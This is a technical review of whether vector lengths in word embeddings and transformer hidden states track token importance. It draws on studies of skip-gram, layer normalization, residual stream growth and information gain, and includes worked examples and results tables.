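# Internal activation magnitudes as proxies for token importance in neural language models

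## What vector length measures and what importance can mean

A language model is a program that estimates the next word in a text or a missing word within it. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that has a direction and a length. Researchers working with the word vectors of the 2010s noticed that function words such as "the" and "of" tended to have short vectors, while proper nouns tended to have long ones. In *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022) summarize the usual interpretation, which is that a vector's direction represents the word's meaning and its length represents the word's relative importance.

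If the length of a token's vector indicates the token's importance, it is a convenient measure. Anyone with access to a model's vectors can compute it in a fraction of a second, without labelled data or extra runs of the model. Whether length indicates importance depends on which of the many vectors a modern model has for each token someone measures, and on what they mean by "important".

### The vectors inside a transformer

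Almost all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the parts of a transformer in the order the computation runs. The model first looks up each token of the text in a table that holds one fixed vector for every token in the vocabulary. This vector is the token's input embedding, and it is the same for "bank" whether the sentence concerns rivers or loans. Each embedding has 768 entries in both BERT-base, a 2018 model that fills gaps using the words on both sides, and the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model that continues a text from left to right.

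A stack of layers then updates the vector. A token's vector at a given layer, once it includes context, is called its hidden state. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Each block adds its output to the existing vector, so the hidden state is a running sum, often called the residual stream.

Inside the attention block, learned matrices turn each token's vector into three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token *j* that it may draw on (multiply matching entries, add up the results) and divides by the square root of the query's dimension, *d*ₕ. The softmax function then converts these scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1:

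*a*ᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*ₕ), output for *i* = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ

If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The output is the weighted sum of the value vectors. Another matrix maps this sum back to the size of the hidden state. A layer runs this procedure several times in parallel, in units called attention heads. BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, so every token has 144 keys and 144 values in addition to its hidden states.

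The output layer stores one vector for each vocabulary word. The dot product of that vector with the final hidden state is the word's score, or logit. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### Why length might matter, and why it might not

The length of a vector is, unless a study names another measure, its L2 norm:

‖*x*‖ = √(*x*₁² + *x*₂² + … + *x*_d²)

The vector (3, 4) has length 5. Some papers report the squared norm, here 25, which ranks vectors in the same order.

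One argument for treating length as a sign of importance is that longer vectors have more influence on the direction of a sum. For example, the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (3, 1), which points nearly the same way as the longer of the two. The cosine measures how closely two directions match. It is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The long vector has a cosine of 0.95 with the sum, and the short one has a cosine of 0.32. Oyama and colleagues cite this argument for word vectors. If a sentence is represented by the sum of its word vectors, the long ones largely determine the direction of that sum.

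The case against using vector length to measure importance starts from the dot product, which depends on direction as well as length. Suppose the output layer's vector for some word is (1, 0). The vector (0, 10) is at right angles to it and adds nothing to that word's logit, while the shorter but aligned vector (1, 0) adds 1. Ferrando and colleagues describe a standard technique, direct logit attribution, that scores each component of a transformer by the dot product between the component's output and the output vector of the predicted word.

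The dot product of two vectors can never exceed the product of their lengths. A vector's length therefore limits how much it can add to a logit, and the angle between the two vectors determines how close it comes to that limit. A very short vector probably makes a small direct contribution, but a long one could make a large or a small one.

Length can also affect confidence. If a hidden state doubles in length and nothing rescales it, every logit doubles. With two candidate words at logits 1 and 0, the probability of the more likely word rises from 0.73 to 0.88, though the ranking stays the same.

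### Four meanings of importance

In one sense, a word's importance is a property of the word in general, regardless of the sentence it appears in. The simplest measure of this is information content, −log *p*(*w*), where *p*(*w*) is the word's probability, so the measure depends only on how rare the word is. *On the Correspondence between the Squared Norm and Information Content* (Amigó, Ghajari et al., 2025) uses this definition. With natural logarithms, a word that makes up one token in twenty, roughly the rate of "the" in English, scores 3.0, and a one-in-a-million word scores 13.8.

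Information gain is subtler. It measures how far the presence of a word shifts the probabilities of the words around it, by means of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(*w*) = Σ *p*(*w*′|*w*) log [*p*(*w*′|*w*) / *p*(*w*′)]

Here *p*(*w*′) is the overall probability of a word *w*′, *p*(*w*′|*w*) is its probability within a few words of *w*, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. In a language with two context words, each with an overall probability of 50%, the gain of *w* is 0 if their shares near *w* are also 50%, and 0.37 if they are 90% and 10%. In text8, a corpus of 17 million tokens, Oyama and colleagues found a gain of 0.04 for "the". The highest gain among words that occur at least ten times was 11.31, for "rajonas", a Lithuanian word for a district. Two equally rare words can differ in gain if one appears in texts on all subjects and the other only in texts about Lithuania. For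 one family of word vectors, a derivation links the squared length to the gain.

However, whether a long vector indicates an informative word depends on how the model was trained. According to *Zipfian Whitening* (2024), training methods that implicitly assume realistic, very unequal word frequencies produce long vectors for informative words, while those that implicitly treat all words as equally likely produce long vectors for frequent words such as "the", which carry little information.

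Importance can also mean how much one prediction on one text changes when a token is removed. Researchers measure this by running the model with and without the token and taking the difference between the outputs. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80 after a prompt that mentions France, and 0.15 after an experimenter deletes "France", the deleted token scores 0.65. Researchers call an importance score faithful when it matches such effects. *NormXLogit* (2024), a method that uses the length of the input embedding in its scores, bases its evaluation on this premise. AOPC, a common summary of deletion tests, averages the drop in the model's confidence as the experimenter removes more of the top-ranked tokens.

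Deletion is the most direct test, but it requires an extra run of the model for every token. It also produces mangled text of a kind that is rare in the model's training data, so part of the change in output may come from the mangling rather than the loss of the token. And when two words give the same clue, deleting either one alone may change nothing. Attribution methods, which score each input token for its influence on the output, sometimes avoid deletion by using gradients, the rates at which the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Ferrando and colleagues point out that popular attribution methods disagree with one another, so a match between vector length and just one of these methods is weaker evidence that length tracks importance than a match with deletion.

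Some studies instead define a token's importance as the attention it receives, measured by summing or averaging its attention weights. These weights are easy to obtain, but researchers generally don't consider them a faithful account of what drives the output. One reason is that each weight multiplies a value vector in the formula above (*a*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ), so a large weight on a tiny vector contributes very little.

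Finally, importance can come from outside judgement, such as a person's choice of keywords in a document or a rule of grammar. In "The keys to the cabinet are missing", English grammar makes "keys" determine the choice between "is" and "are", although "cabinet" is closer to the verb. Such judgements give each token a yes-or-no label.

A word's information content can differ from its effect on a model's output. In the review "Leonardo said the film was not good", the name has far more information content than "not". But if a model classifies reviews as positive or negative, deleting the name should hardly change its answer, while deleting "not" should flip it. No single measure of vector length can rank both words correctly in both senses, so showing that length tracks one sense of importance is little evidence that it tracks the other.

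When importance is a number, such as information content or a deletion score, researchers often report its correlation with vector length, which ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points fit a straight line, while Spearman correlation measures only how well the two rankings agree. When importance is a yes-or-no label, researchers usually report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen important token has a longer vector than a randomly chosen unimportant one. For example, if the important tokens have lengths 5 and 3 and the others have lengths 4 and 1, the important token has the longer vector in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means that important tokens tend to have shorter vectors.

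### Layer normalization

The addition argument has a gap when it comes to transformers. It assumes that vectors enter the sum at their own lengths, and a transformer resets those lengths over and over, in a step that goes by the name of layer normalization. For a vector *x* with *d* entries, whose mean is μ and whose standard deviation is σ, the step is

LN(*x*) = γ ⊙ (*x* − μ)/σ + β

where γ (the gain) and β (the bias) are vectors of learned numbers and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Take (2, 4, 4, 6). The mean is 4 and the standard deviation 1.41, so before gain and bias the result is (−1.41, 0, 0, 1.41), which has length 2. The vector (20, 40, 40, 60) is ten times as long and gives exactly the same result.

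Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023) prove in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* that LayerNorm gives every vector the same length before it applies the gains and bias. By the definition of the standard deviation, *x* − μ has length √*d* · σ, so dividing by σ leaves a vector of length √*d*. If all gains equal *c* and the bias is zero, the output has length *c*√*d*, or 27.7*c* for *d* = 768, whatever the length of the input. Many recent models, including the Llama family, use RMSNorm, a simpler variant that skips subtracting the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries. Its output has the same length.

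In real models the gains are unequal, so output lengths vary somewhat. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) shows that the outputs then lie on an ellipsoid instead of a sphere. For example, RMSNorm with gains of 2 and 1 gives a two-entry vector a length of 2.83 if it lies along the first axis and 1.41 if it lies along the second. This difference depends only on the vector's direction, because normalization removes its original length.

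To see how much variation survives in practice, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and recorded the vectors before and after each normalization step (*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, 2024). The table shows their figures for five of the models at the normalization step before attention.

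| Model | √*d* | Length before (mean ± SD) | Largest before | Length after (mean ± SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 40.0 | 236.85 ± 37.02 | 7186.44 | 21.42 ± 0.47 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 45.3 | 811.84 ± 40.29 | 5961.95 | 6.69 ± 0.26 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 64.0 | 216.04 ± 24.61 | 3119.49 | 79.65 ± 1.56 |
| Llama-2-7B | 64.0 | 44.30 ± 19.55 | 3287.86 | 26.21 ± 0.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | 64.0 | 12.12 ± 3.15 | 549.19 | 29.46 ± 0.59 |

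Gupta and colleagues write that gain and bias alter the length only marginally, but in their measurements GPT-Neo's vectors end up at about 15% of √*d* and Pythia's exceed it by a quarter. The spread in length between tokens, which is what matters for a proxy, does become small. In Llama-3-8B the standard deviation falls from 26% of the mean to 2%. GPT-Neo is an exception, with a spread of only 5% before normalization and 4% after it.

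One reason to equalize vector lengths is that when lengths differ, some tokens may be unable to receive the highest attention score, whatever the query. This happens when a token's vector lies in the space enclosed by the others. Brody and colleagues trained a very small language model, with four layers and eight-entry vectors, and removed the rescaling from its normalization. In every layer, at least 32% of tokens then could not receive the highest score, compared with none when the rescaling was kept. The researchers expect the effect to matter less in large models, where vectors have so many dimensions that few are enclosed.

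Attention adds up value vectors, which the model computes from normalized hidden states, so a token doesn't contribute more to the sum just because its hidden state is long. Value vectors can still differ in length because the matrix that produces them stretches some directions more than others.

The right-angle example also needs correcting for models that normalize just before the output layer. Under RMSNorm with gains of 1, the aligned vector (1, 0) on its own becomes (1.41, 0) and yields a logit of 1.41. Adding the perpendicular vector (0, 10) makes the hidden state (1, 10), which normalizes to (0.14, 1.41) and yields a logit of 0.14. The long vector contributes nothing to the logit directly, but it reduces the aligned vector's contribution to about a tenth. A deletion test would detect this effect, but direct logit attribution applied to the raw vectors would not.

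### Normalizing after each layer or before it

Models differ in where this step sits. Writing *f* for an attention or feed-forward block, *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) contrasts the two arrangements as follows:

post-norm: LN(*x* + *f*(*x*)), pre-norm: *x* + *f*(LN(*x*))

The original transformer, BERT and RoBERTa are post-norm. GPT-2 and most large models since are pre-norm, usually with one more normalization after the last layer. Models switched to pre-norm because it makes training more stable. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proved that post-norm models start out with large gradients near the output layer, so their training has to begin with a low learning rate, and that pre-norm models do not have this problem.

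In both arrangements the attention block receives normalized vectors, but the hidden state recorded between layers differs. In a post-norm model, that vector has just been normalized, so its length carries little information. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, ran about 739,000 sentences from novels through several models. For the sixth layer of BERT-base, they list 34 example tokens, from the very common "his" to the rare "wisconsin". The mean squared lengths range from 441.0 to 501.3, which corresponds to lengths of about 21.0 to 22.4. The stopword "once" has a mean squared length of 494.1, slightly above the 485.6 for "winked".

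Measuring the length of a word's average vector gives a different result from measuring each of its vectors and averaging the lengths. In BERT, the average vector of "once" across its contexts has a squared length of 239.9, and that of "winked" has 404.5. The vectors of "once" point in many directions and partly cancel, while those of "winked" point in roughly the same direction. For any word, the mean squared length equals the squared length of the mean vector plus the variance. This total is nearly constant across words in BERT, so a word with a long average vector is one whose vectors vary little. A study that reports "the length of a word's BERT vector" may be measuring the length of the average vector or the average length of the vectors. GPT-2 does not constrain the total, and Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found that it varied more from word to word.

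Pre-norm hidden states keep their lengths, which grow because each layer adds two more vectors to the sum and nothing scales it back. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that, in the simplest case, *L* independent vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length about √*L*. By that rule, the length would grow by a factor of 2.9 between layers 5 and 41. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) reports growth of about 4.5% per layer over that stretch in GPT-2 XL, which compounds to nearly fivefold. The added vectors are therefore not independent vectors of constant size. Heimersheim and Turner propose that a layer cannot easily erase what earlier layers added, because its input does not include the true scale of the hidden state, but can outweigh it by adding something a little larger.

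The pattern is common but not universal. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B on ten mathematics problems. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) derives an upper bound for pre-norm models that is exponential in the number of layers. This bound allows such growth but does not prove that it must occur. Heimersheim and Turner were surprised to find stretches where length shrinks in some models from the research group EleutherAI.

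In a pre-norm model, the length of a hidden state does not affect what the next block computes, because normalization first removes any differences in length between tokens (*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, 2026). But the longer the state, the less a given update changes its direction. An update of length 1 at right angles to a hidden state of length 1 turns it by 45 degrees, while the same update turns a state of length 10 by less than 6 degrees. Csordás and colleagues make the same point about depth, since it is harder for later layers to change the direction of a sum that has already grown long. A long vector may therefore belong to a token whose representation has largely settled, which does not necessarily mean that the token matters much to the prediction.

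In GPT-2 XL, the hidden state of an unremarkable token is about five times as long at layer 41 as at layer 5, so ranking tokens by length across layers mostly sorts them by depth. Comparisons make sense within one layer, or after dividing each length by its layer's average. Even then, a few positions need separate treatment. The largest lengths in the table are 7 to 74 times the mean, probably because of massive activations, which are single entries far larger than the rest. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) tracks how these develop over training. Heimersheim and Turner also saw irregular growth curves at the first position of a text and at padding tokens, which fill up short inputs and have no meaning.

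## Word vector length in skip-gram models

Skip-gram is a method for learning word vectors, released in 2013 as part of the program word2vec. It moves a window along a text and trains a small network to predict the surrounding words from the word in the middle. The result is one vector per word, whatever the context. The program's other method, CBOW (continuous bag of words), predicts the middle word from its neighbours.

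Most applications compared only the directions of skip-gram word vectors. On word2vec's discussion forum, some users argued that a vector's length reflects only how often the word occurs, while others thought it also reflects how similar the word's contexts are. Schakel and Wilson (2015), in *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words*, took the second view and proposed using length together with frequency to measure a word's significance in a corpus.

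### Length and frequency in physics abstracts

Schakel and Wilson trained 100-dimensional skip-gram vectors on the titles and abstracts of about 29,000 papers in theoretical high-energy physics, 3.2 million tokens in all. The table shows a few of the words from this corpus.

| Word | Occurrences | Vector length |
|---|---|---|
| october | 11 | 3.83 |
| june | 73 | 5.95 |
| inflation | 571 | 4.64 |
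| may | 2,229 | 2.23 |
| holes | 2,465 | 3.41 |
| two | 7,286 | 2.03 |
| gauge | 15,536 | 2.13 |
| the | 257,866 | 1.49 |

In these abstracts, the names of months nearly always give the date of a conference or school, so their contexts are alike, and the more frequent months tend to have longer vectors. "May" occurs far more often than any other month but has the shortest vector, because it is usually the auxiliary verb and appears in many kinds of sentences. Schakel and Wilson explain that during training each context pulls the vector in its own direction, and pulls in different directions partly cancel.

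They plotted vector length against word frequency for the whole vocabulary. At any frequency, the lengths lie within a narrow band, which rises until about 30 occurrences and then falls, with stopwords and punctuation at the bottom. They attribute the rise to rare words, which tend to appear in consistent contexts, so their vectors grow longer with more occurrences. They attribute the fall to common words appearing in more and more different contexts.

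Nouns and adjectives covered nearly the whole plot. Function words lay in a strip along the bottom, and verbs overlapped with them, which somewhat surprised the researchers. Proper nouns separated clearly from function words once both were frequent enough. The evidence is a scatter plot, with no measure of how well a cut-off on vector length would distinguish proper nouns from function words.

A long vector indicates that a word appears in distinctive contexts, not that it is central to the corpus's subject matter. Gauge theory is one of the main subjects of the corpus, yet the vector for "gauge" is hardly longer than the one for "two". The longest vectors among frequent words belong to terms such as "inflation" and "holes" (from "black holes"), which come from general relativity, a peripheral subject in this corpus.

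### Varying frequency and context separately

In ordinary text, more frequent words also tend to appear in more varied contexts. Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, separated frequency from variety of context by editing the training text, 482 million words of Wikipedia, and using the CBOW method. In their first experiment, they replaced each occurrence of a word such as "protestant" at random with one of a series of invented words. The first invented word took about half of the occurrences, the second a quarter, and so on. These words had roughly the same contexts and differed only in frequency. Within each series, the more frequent words had longer vectors.

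The second experiment held frequency constant and added noise. It replaced a word with seven invented words of equal frequency and scattered a share of each one's occurrences at random through the corpus, from none for the first to all for the seventh. Vector length fell roughly linearly as that share grew. A meaningless word spread evenly over the corpus had a vector about 2.5 long at every frequency where training had settled its direction.

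Wilson and Schakel conclude that, among words of similar frequency, vector length measures how distinctive a word's contexts are. They tested only one main configuration of CBOW, so the experiment doesn't settle how skip-gram behaves. It shows, however, that ranking words by length without correcting for frequency can mix the effects of frequency and context distinctiveness.

### Length as a weight in comparing sentences

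In *Word Rotator's Distance*, Yokoi, Takahashi and colleagues (2020) tested whether a word vector's length is useful as a weight. The task was to predict people's ratings of how similar two sentences are in meaning. A simple program adds up the word vectors of each sentence and takes the cosine of the two sums. They ran it once with the original vectors and once with every vector scaled to length 1.

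They also compared two methods that match individual words across sentences. Both treat a sentence as a set of piles of earth, one per word, and compute the least effort needed to turn one set into the other. The older method, Word Mover's Distance (WMD), makes the piles equal and measures how far earth moves by the straight-line distance between word vectors. Word Rotator's Distance (WRD) makes each pile proportional to the word's vector length and measures distance as 1 minus the cosine. The table gives the Pearson correlations with human ratings for vectors from word2vec and two related programs, GloVe and fastText.

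| Method | GloVe | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, original lengths | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Sum, all lengths equal | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| WMD, equal weights | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| WRD, length as weight | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| WMD, weights from word frequency | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Removing the lengths makes the sums worse for all three kinds of vector, which is good evidence that the lengths carry some useful weighting. The gain from WMD to WRD is harder to interpret because the cost function changes along with the weights. The last row uses a standard formula that gives common words less weight and ignores vector length, and it beats the raw lengths by 3 to 7 points. WRD overtook it only after Yokoi and colleagues had transformed the vectors in several steps, one of which multiplies them by the same kind of frequency weight.

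Vector length makes it harder to judge whether two single words are similar. The vector for "noodle" is closer in direction to the vector for "pho", a Vietnamese noodle dish, than to the one for "snack". But it is closer to "snack" by straight-line distance, which also depends on the difference in length.

Researchers have since shaped vector lengths deliberately for this purpose. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) describes fixed word vectors trained using a larger sentence model. Among the 10,000 most frequent words of the Brown Corpus, a collection of English texts, nouns and proper nouns had the longest vectors on average after the procedure. The Spearman correlation between vector length and frequency rank rose from 0.39 to 0.49 over the procedure, meaning that the vectors of common words became shorter relative to those of rarer words.

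### From information gain to squared length

Oyama and colleagues used the training objective to explain why skip-gram produces such lengths. Their explanation applies to skip-gram with negative sampling, the usual variant, which gives every word *w* a word vector *u*(*w*), used when the word is in the middle of the window, and a context vector *v*(*w*), used when it is a neighbour.

For each real pair of a word *w* and a neighbour *w*′, the program draws ν random words from a noise distribution *q*, which is roughly the overall word distribution with the differences in frequency toned down. The network has to tell the real neighbour from the random ones, using only the dot product of the two vectors. If training reaches a perfect solution, the dot product gives the correct probability that a neighbour is real:

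*p*(*w*′|*w*) / [*p*(*w*′|*w*) + ν*q*(*w*′)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−*u*(*w*) · *v*(*w*′))]

Cross-multiplying turns this into a formula for the probability of each neighbour:

*p*(*w*′|*w*) = ν*q*(*w*′) exp(*u*(*w*) · *v*(*w*′))

Statisticians call distributions of this shape an exponential family. The general form, for any vector *u*, is

*p*(*w*′|*u*) = *q*(*w*′) exp(*u* · *v*(*w*′) − ψ(*u*))

where ψ(*u*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under perfect training, it equals −log ν at every word's vector. The benefit of the general form is that every point *u* in the space, including points where no word sits, now stands for a distribution over neighbours.

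The function ψ has two convenient properties. Its slope at *u*, written η(*u*), is the average context vector under the distribution *p*(·|*u*). Its curvature there is *G*(*u*), the covariance matrix of the context vectors, which records how widely they spread in each direction. The KL divergence between the distributions at two points is exactly

KL(*u*₁, *u*₂) = (*u*₁ − *u*₂) · η(*u*₁) − ψ(*u*₁) + ψ(*u*₂)

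Near *u*₁, a second-order approximation replaces ψ(*u*₂) by its value at *u*₁, plus a slope term, plus half a curvature term. The value and the slope term cancel against the rest of the formula, which leaves

2KL(*u*₁, *u*₂) ≈ (*u*₁ − *u*₂)ᵀ *G* (*u*₁ − *u*₂)

The right-hand side is a squared distance in which *G* sets the scale for each direction. So for points that are not too far apart, the divergence between distributions behaves like squared distance between vectors.

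The approximation is excellent for small shifts from the overall distribution but poor for large ones. Suppose there are two context words, with one-entry vectors 1 and −1, and each has an overall probability of 50%. The point *u* = 0 then represents the overall distribution, and *G* is 1. A word whose neighbours split 60 to 40 has *u* = 0.203. Its squared distance from 0 is 0.041, and twice its information gain is 0.040. For a 90 to 10 split, the squared distance is 1.21, but twice the gain is only 0.74.

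To get from a distance to a length, Oyama and colleagues assume that some point *u*₀ stands for the overall word distribution. Information gain is the divergence of a word's neighbours from that distribution, so

2KL(*w*) ≈ (*u*(*w*) − *u*₀)ᵀ *G* (*u*(*w*) − *u*₀)

Training doesn't produce *u*₀, so they substitute *ū*, the average of all word vectors weighted by frequency, and show that the error is small when the vectors have many dimensions. Subtracting *ū* from every vector is called centring. The remaining step is to multiply by the square root of the matrix *G*, which absorbs the scale factors:

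*ũ*(*w*) = *G*^½ (*u*(*w*) − *ū*), and so 2KL(*w*) ≈ ‖*ũ*(*w*)‖²

The researchers call this step whitening for convenience, although ordinary whitening divides out the spread of the word vectors themselves. After this step, the squared length of a word's transformed vector is close to twice the word's information gain.

### The fit in text8

The derivation applies to transformed vectors and assumes ideal training, and information gains in real text are far above the range where the toy approximation works. Whether raw vector lengths follow the gain in practice therefore has to be measured. Oyama and colleagues trained 300-dimensional vectors on text8, with 100 passes through the corpus, and calculated each word's gain directly from co-occurrence counts.

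Across the 1,820 words that occur more than 1,000 times, a straight line relating the raw squared length to the gain accounts for 83% of the variation (R² = 0.831). The fit was much weaker for the entropy of a word's neighbours, which measures how evenly they are spread over the vocabulary, and for information content, with an R² of about 0.4 each. Amigó and colleagues later tested the relation between information content and vector length in other text embeddings. So for common words, the length of a skip-gram vector reflects which words appear nearby much better than it reflects the word's rarity.

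The transformation mainly fixes the scale. The theory predicts a slope of 1 between twice the gain and the squared length. The slope was 0.909 with *u*₀ estimated from the vectors of "the", "of" and "and", and 1.384 with the average *ū* instead, as in the final formula. Both slopes are of the right order of magnitude but don't match the prediction exactly. The scale doesn't affect how words are ranked.

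Similar patterns appeared in vectors trained on 2.4 billion tokens of Wikipedia text and in two sets of vectors that other groups had published. However, the linear relationship depended heavily on the amount of training. On Wikipedia, it held after 100 passes through the text but not after 10. The 100 passes took about eight days of processor time, compared with 20 hours for the 10 passes.

### Two distortions in rare words

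The fit excludes words that occur 1,000 times or fewer, which make up the large majority of the vocabulary. Both quantities are unreliable for these words.

Measured information gain is too high for rare words because their samples are small. Oyama and colleagues counted ten words on either side of each occurrence, so a word that occurs ten times has at most 200 neighbours. Nearly all of the 254,000 words in the vocabulary are missing from that sample, so the distribution of neighbours differs greatly from the overall distribution even if the word appears at random. To measure this effect, the researchers shuffled the entire corpus. Shuffling removes any relationship between a word and its neighbours, so every gain should be zero, but the measured gains for rare words were still very large.

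Vector length has the opposite problem when training is short. After 10 passes through Wikipedia, words with fewer than 100 occurrences had shorter vectors, as in the plot from the physics abstracts. Oyama and colleagues attribute this to insufficient training, since vectors start out tiny and rare words receive few updates. On this reading, the rising part of the curve reflects how much training a word received rather than how consistent its contexts are. Insufficient training may also explain the result for the invented words in Wikipedia. Information gain depends only on a word's contexts, so words with identical contexts should have equally long vectors once training is complete. Wilson and Schakel found that the more frequent words had longer vectors after 10 passes, though they used CBOW rather than skip-gram.

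Frequency also affects the directions of word vectors. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) found in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* that skip-gram, GloVe and fastText vectors tend to make frequent words look similar to each other. A link between frequency and similarity remained when they shuffled the text, so it can't come from meaning. Measures of gender or ethnic bias that rely on such similarities could change sign when word frequencies changed.

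Oyama and colleagues corrected information gain by making ten shuffled copies of the corpus, averaging each word's gain over them, and subtracting that average from the gain in the real text. They didn't correct vector length the same way because training new vectors on every copy would have taken too much computation. Instead, they sorted words into narrow frequency bins of at least 50 words. For each bin, they found the lower 3 percentile, which is the squared length that only 3% of the bin's words fall below, and subtracted it from the squared length of every word in the bin.

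This correction assumes that the shortest vectors in a bin belong to words with almost no information, so their length must come from frequency. If a word has a squared length of 12 and the floor of its bin is 9, its corrected value is 3. But rarer words are somewhat more informative on average, and subtracting the floor may remove part of that real difference along with the error.

### Names, general terms and keywords

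Oyama and colleagues tested whether the correction helps distinguish 10,561 proper nouns in text8 from 4,771 verbs and 2,695 adjectives. The table shows the AUROC for three measures, before and after correction.

| Measure | Verbs, raw | Verbs, corrected | Adjectives, raw | Adjectives, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared length | 0.656 | 0.842 | 0.626 | 0.728 |
| Information gain | 0.651 | 0.826 | 0.613 | 0.699 |
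| Entropy of neighbours | 0.582 | 0.715 | 0.581 | 0.645 |

Raw length is a weak signal for distinguishing proper nouns from verbs and adjectives. Corrected length works fairly well for verbs and moderately well for adjectives, slightly better than the information gain it is supposed to approximate. However, the labels are rough. Because the text is all in lower case, the "proper nouns" are nouns that also appear in a list of names, and they include "storm", "sale", "duty" and "miracle". The test therefore partly compares ordinary nouns with verbs.

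The second test used pairs in which one word is more general than the other, such as "cat" and "munchkin", a breed of cat. The general word, or hypernym, should appear in more varied contexts and have the shorter vector. General words are also usually more frequent, so a method could score well just by picking the more frequent word. Oyama and colleagues therefore split the pairs in four published collections by whether the general or the specific word is more frequent, and averaged the accuracy over the two groups.

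| Measure | General word more frequent | General word rarer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Squared length, raw | 94.07% | 24.89% | 59.48% |
| Squared length, corrected | 75.86% | 61.81% | 68.84% |
| Information gain, corrected | 65.90% | 62.94% | 64.42% |

Raw vector length behaves much like word frequency, and when the general word is the rarer one, it is wrong three times out of four. It also scores lower than SLQS, an older measure that compares the typical entropy of each word's neighbours and averages 62.76%. After correction, length scores highest of all the measures.

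The correction improves accuracy only when both halves get equal weight. The halves differ in size, since the general word is more frequent in 5,503 of the 8,158 pairs. If every pair counts equally instead, the published accuracies work out to 71.7% for raw length, 70.4% for corrected length and 67.5% for frequency. The correction therefore doesn't help find general words in ordinary data, but it does show that length contains information beyond frequency, which was the purpose of the split.

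The researchers also ranked the words in each document by information gain multiplied by frequency and compared the ranking with keywords chosen by people. This method beat frequency alone on 10 of 15 collections, but frequency did better on the three collections of paper abstracts, "kdd", "www" and "Inspec". The researchers did not test vector length because a single short document has too little text to train vectors. The results support information gain as a measure of importance, but they support vector length only to the extent that it follows information gain.

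### The same theory in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2

A language model's output layer also takes dot products and applies a softmax, so its predictions have the same exponential form. Oyama and colleagues extended the derivation, with small changes, to the final hidden states of such models. The gain then measures how far the model's prediction at one position departs from the average prediction, rather than how much a word reveals about its neighbours, as in skip-gram.

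GPT-2 predicts the next token, so a large gain at "San" would mean that its prediction of what follows is specific. That could happen after an informative word, but also after an uninformative one in a fixed phrase. The theory therefore links length to how specific a prediction is, which doesn't imply that the token at that position is important.

The study tested four models on 2,000 sentences. It questions the assumption that some vector represents the overall word distribution, so it uses the hidden state with the smallest gain as the reference point and measures squared distances from it. The table shows the R² between these distances and the gain, before and after whitening.

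| Model | R², raw | R², whitened |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.183 | 0.003 |
| RoBERTa | 0.557 | 0.196 |
| GPT-2 | 0.054 | 0.431 |
| Llama 2 | 0.112 | 0.127 |

Oyama and colleagues conclude that an approximately linear relationship appears to hold overall, though they grant that there is room for discussion. That seems generous, because only RoBERTa has a reasonable fit before whitening, and whitening, which the theory requires, makes the fit worse in two of the four models. They also report cosines of 0.81 to 0.98 between the list of gains and the list of squared distances, but two lists of positive numbers usually have a high cosine. For example, (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) have a cosine of 0.71 even though they are in reverse order.

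The work's stated limits are that its theory requires either skip-gram with negative sampling or a softmax output and assumes perfect training.

### Sense vectors that grow with frequency

One result seems to show the opposite, that more common word senses have longer vectors. Some methods give each sense of a word its own vector, so that "bank" has one for rivers and one for money. Zhou and Bollegala (2022), in *On the Curious Case of ℓ2 norm of Sense Embeddings*, trained such vectors with GloVe and with skip-gram on SemCor, a corpus in which people have marked the sense of each word. A vector's squared length rose with the logarithm of its sense's frequency, with a Pearson correlation of 0.437 for GloVe and 0.440 for skip-gram.

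Choosing the sense with the longest skip-gram vector identified a word's most frequent sense in SemCor 95.6% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the best earlier method and 67.6% for random choice. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the vectors came from the same sense-labeled text that defined the right answers, and counting the labels would have given a perfect score. Still, adding vector length to an existing system that identifies a word's sense in a sentence raised its F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, from 75.4 to 76.9. With a stronger system, the change was between −0.2 and +0.4 points.

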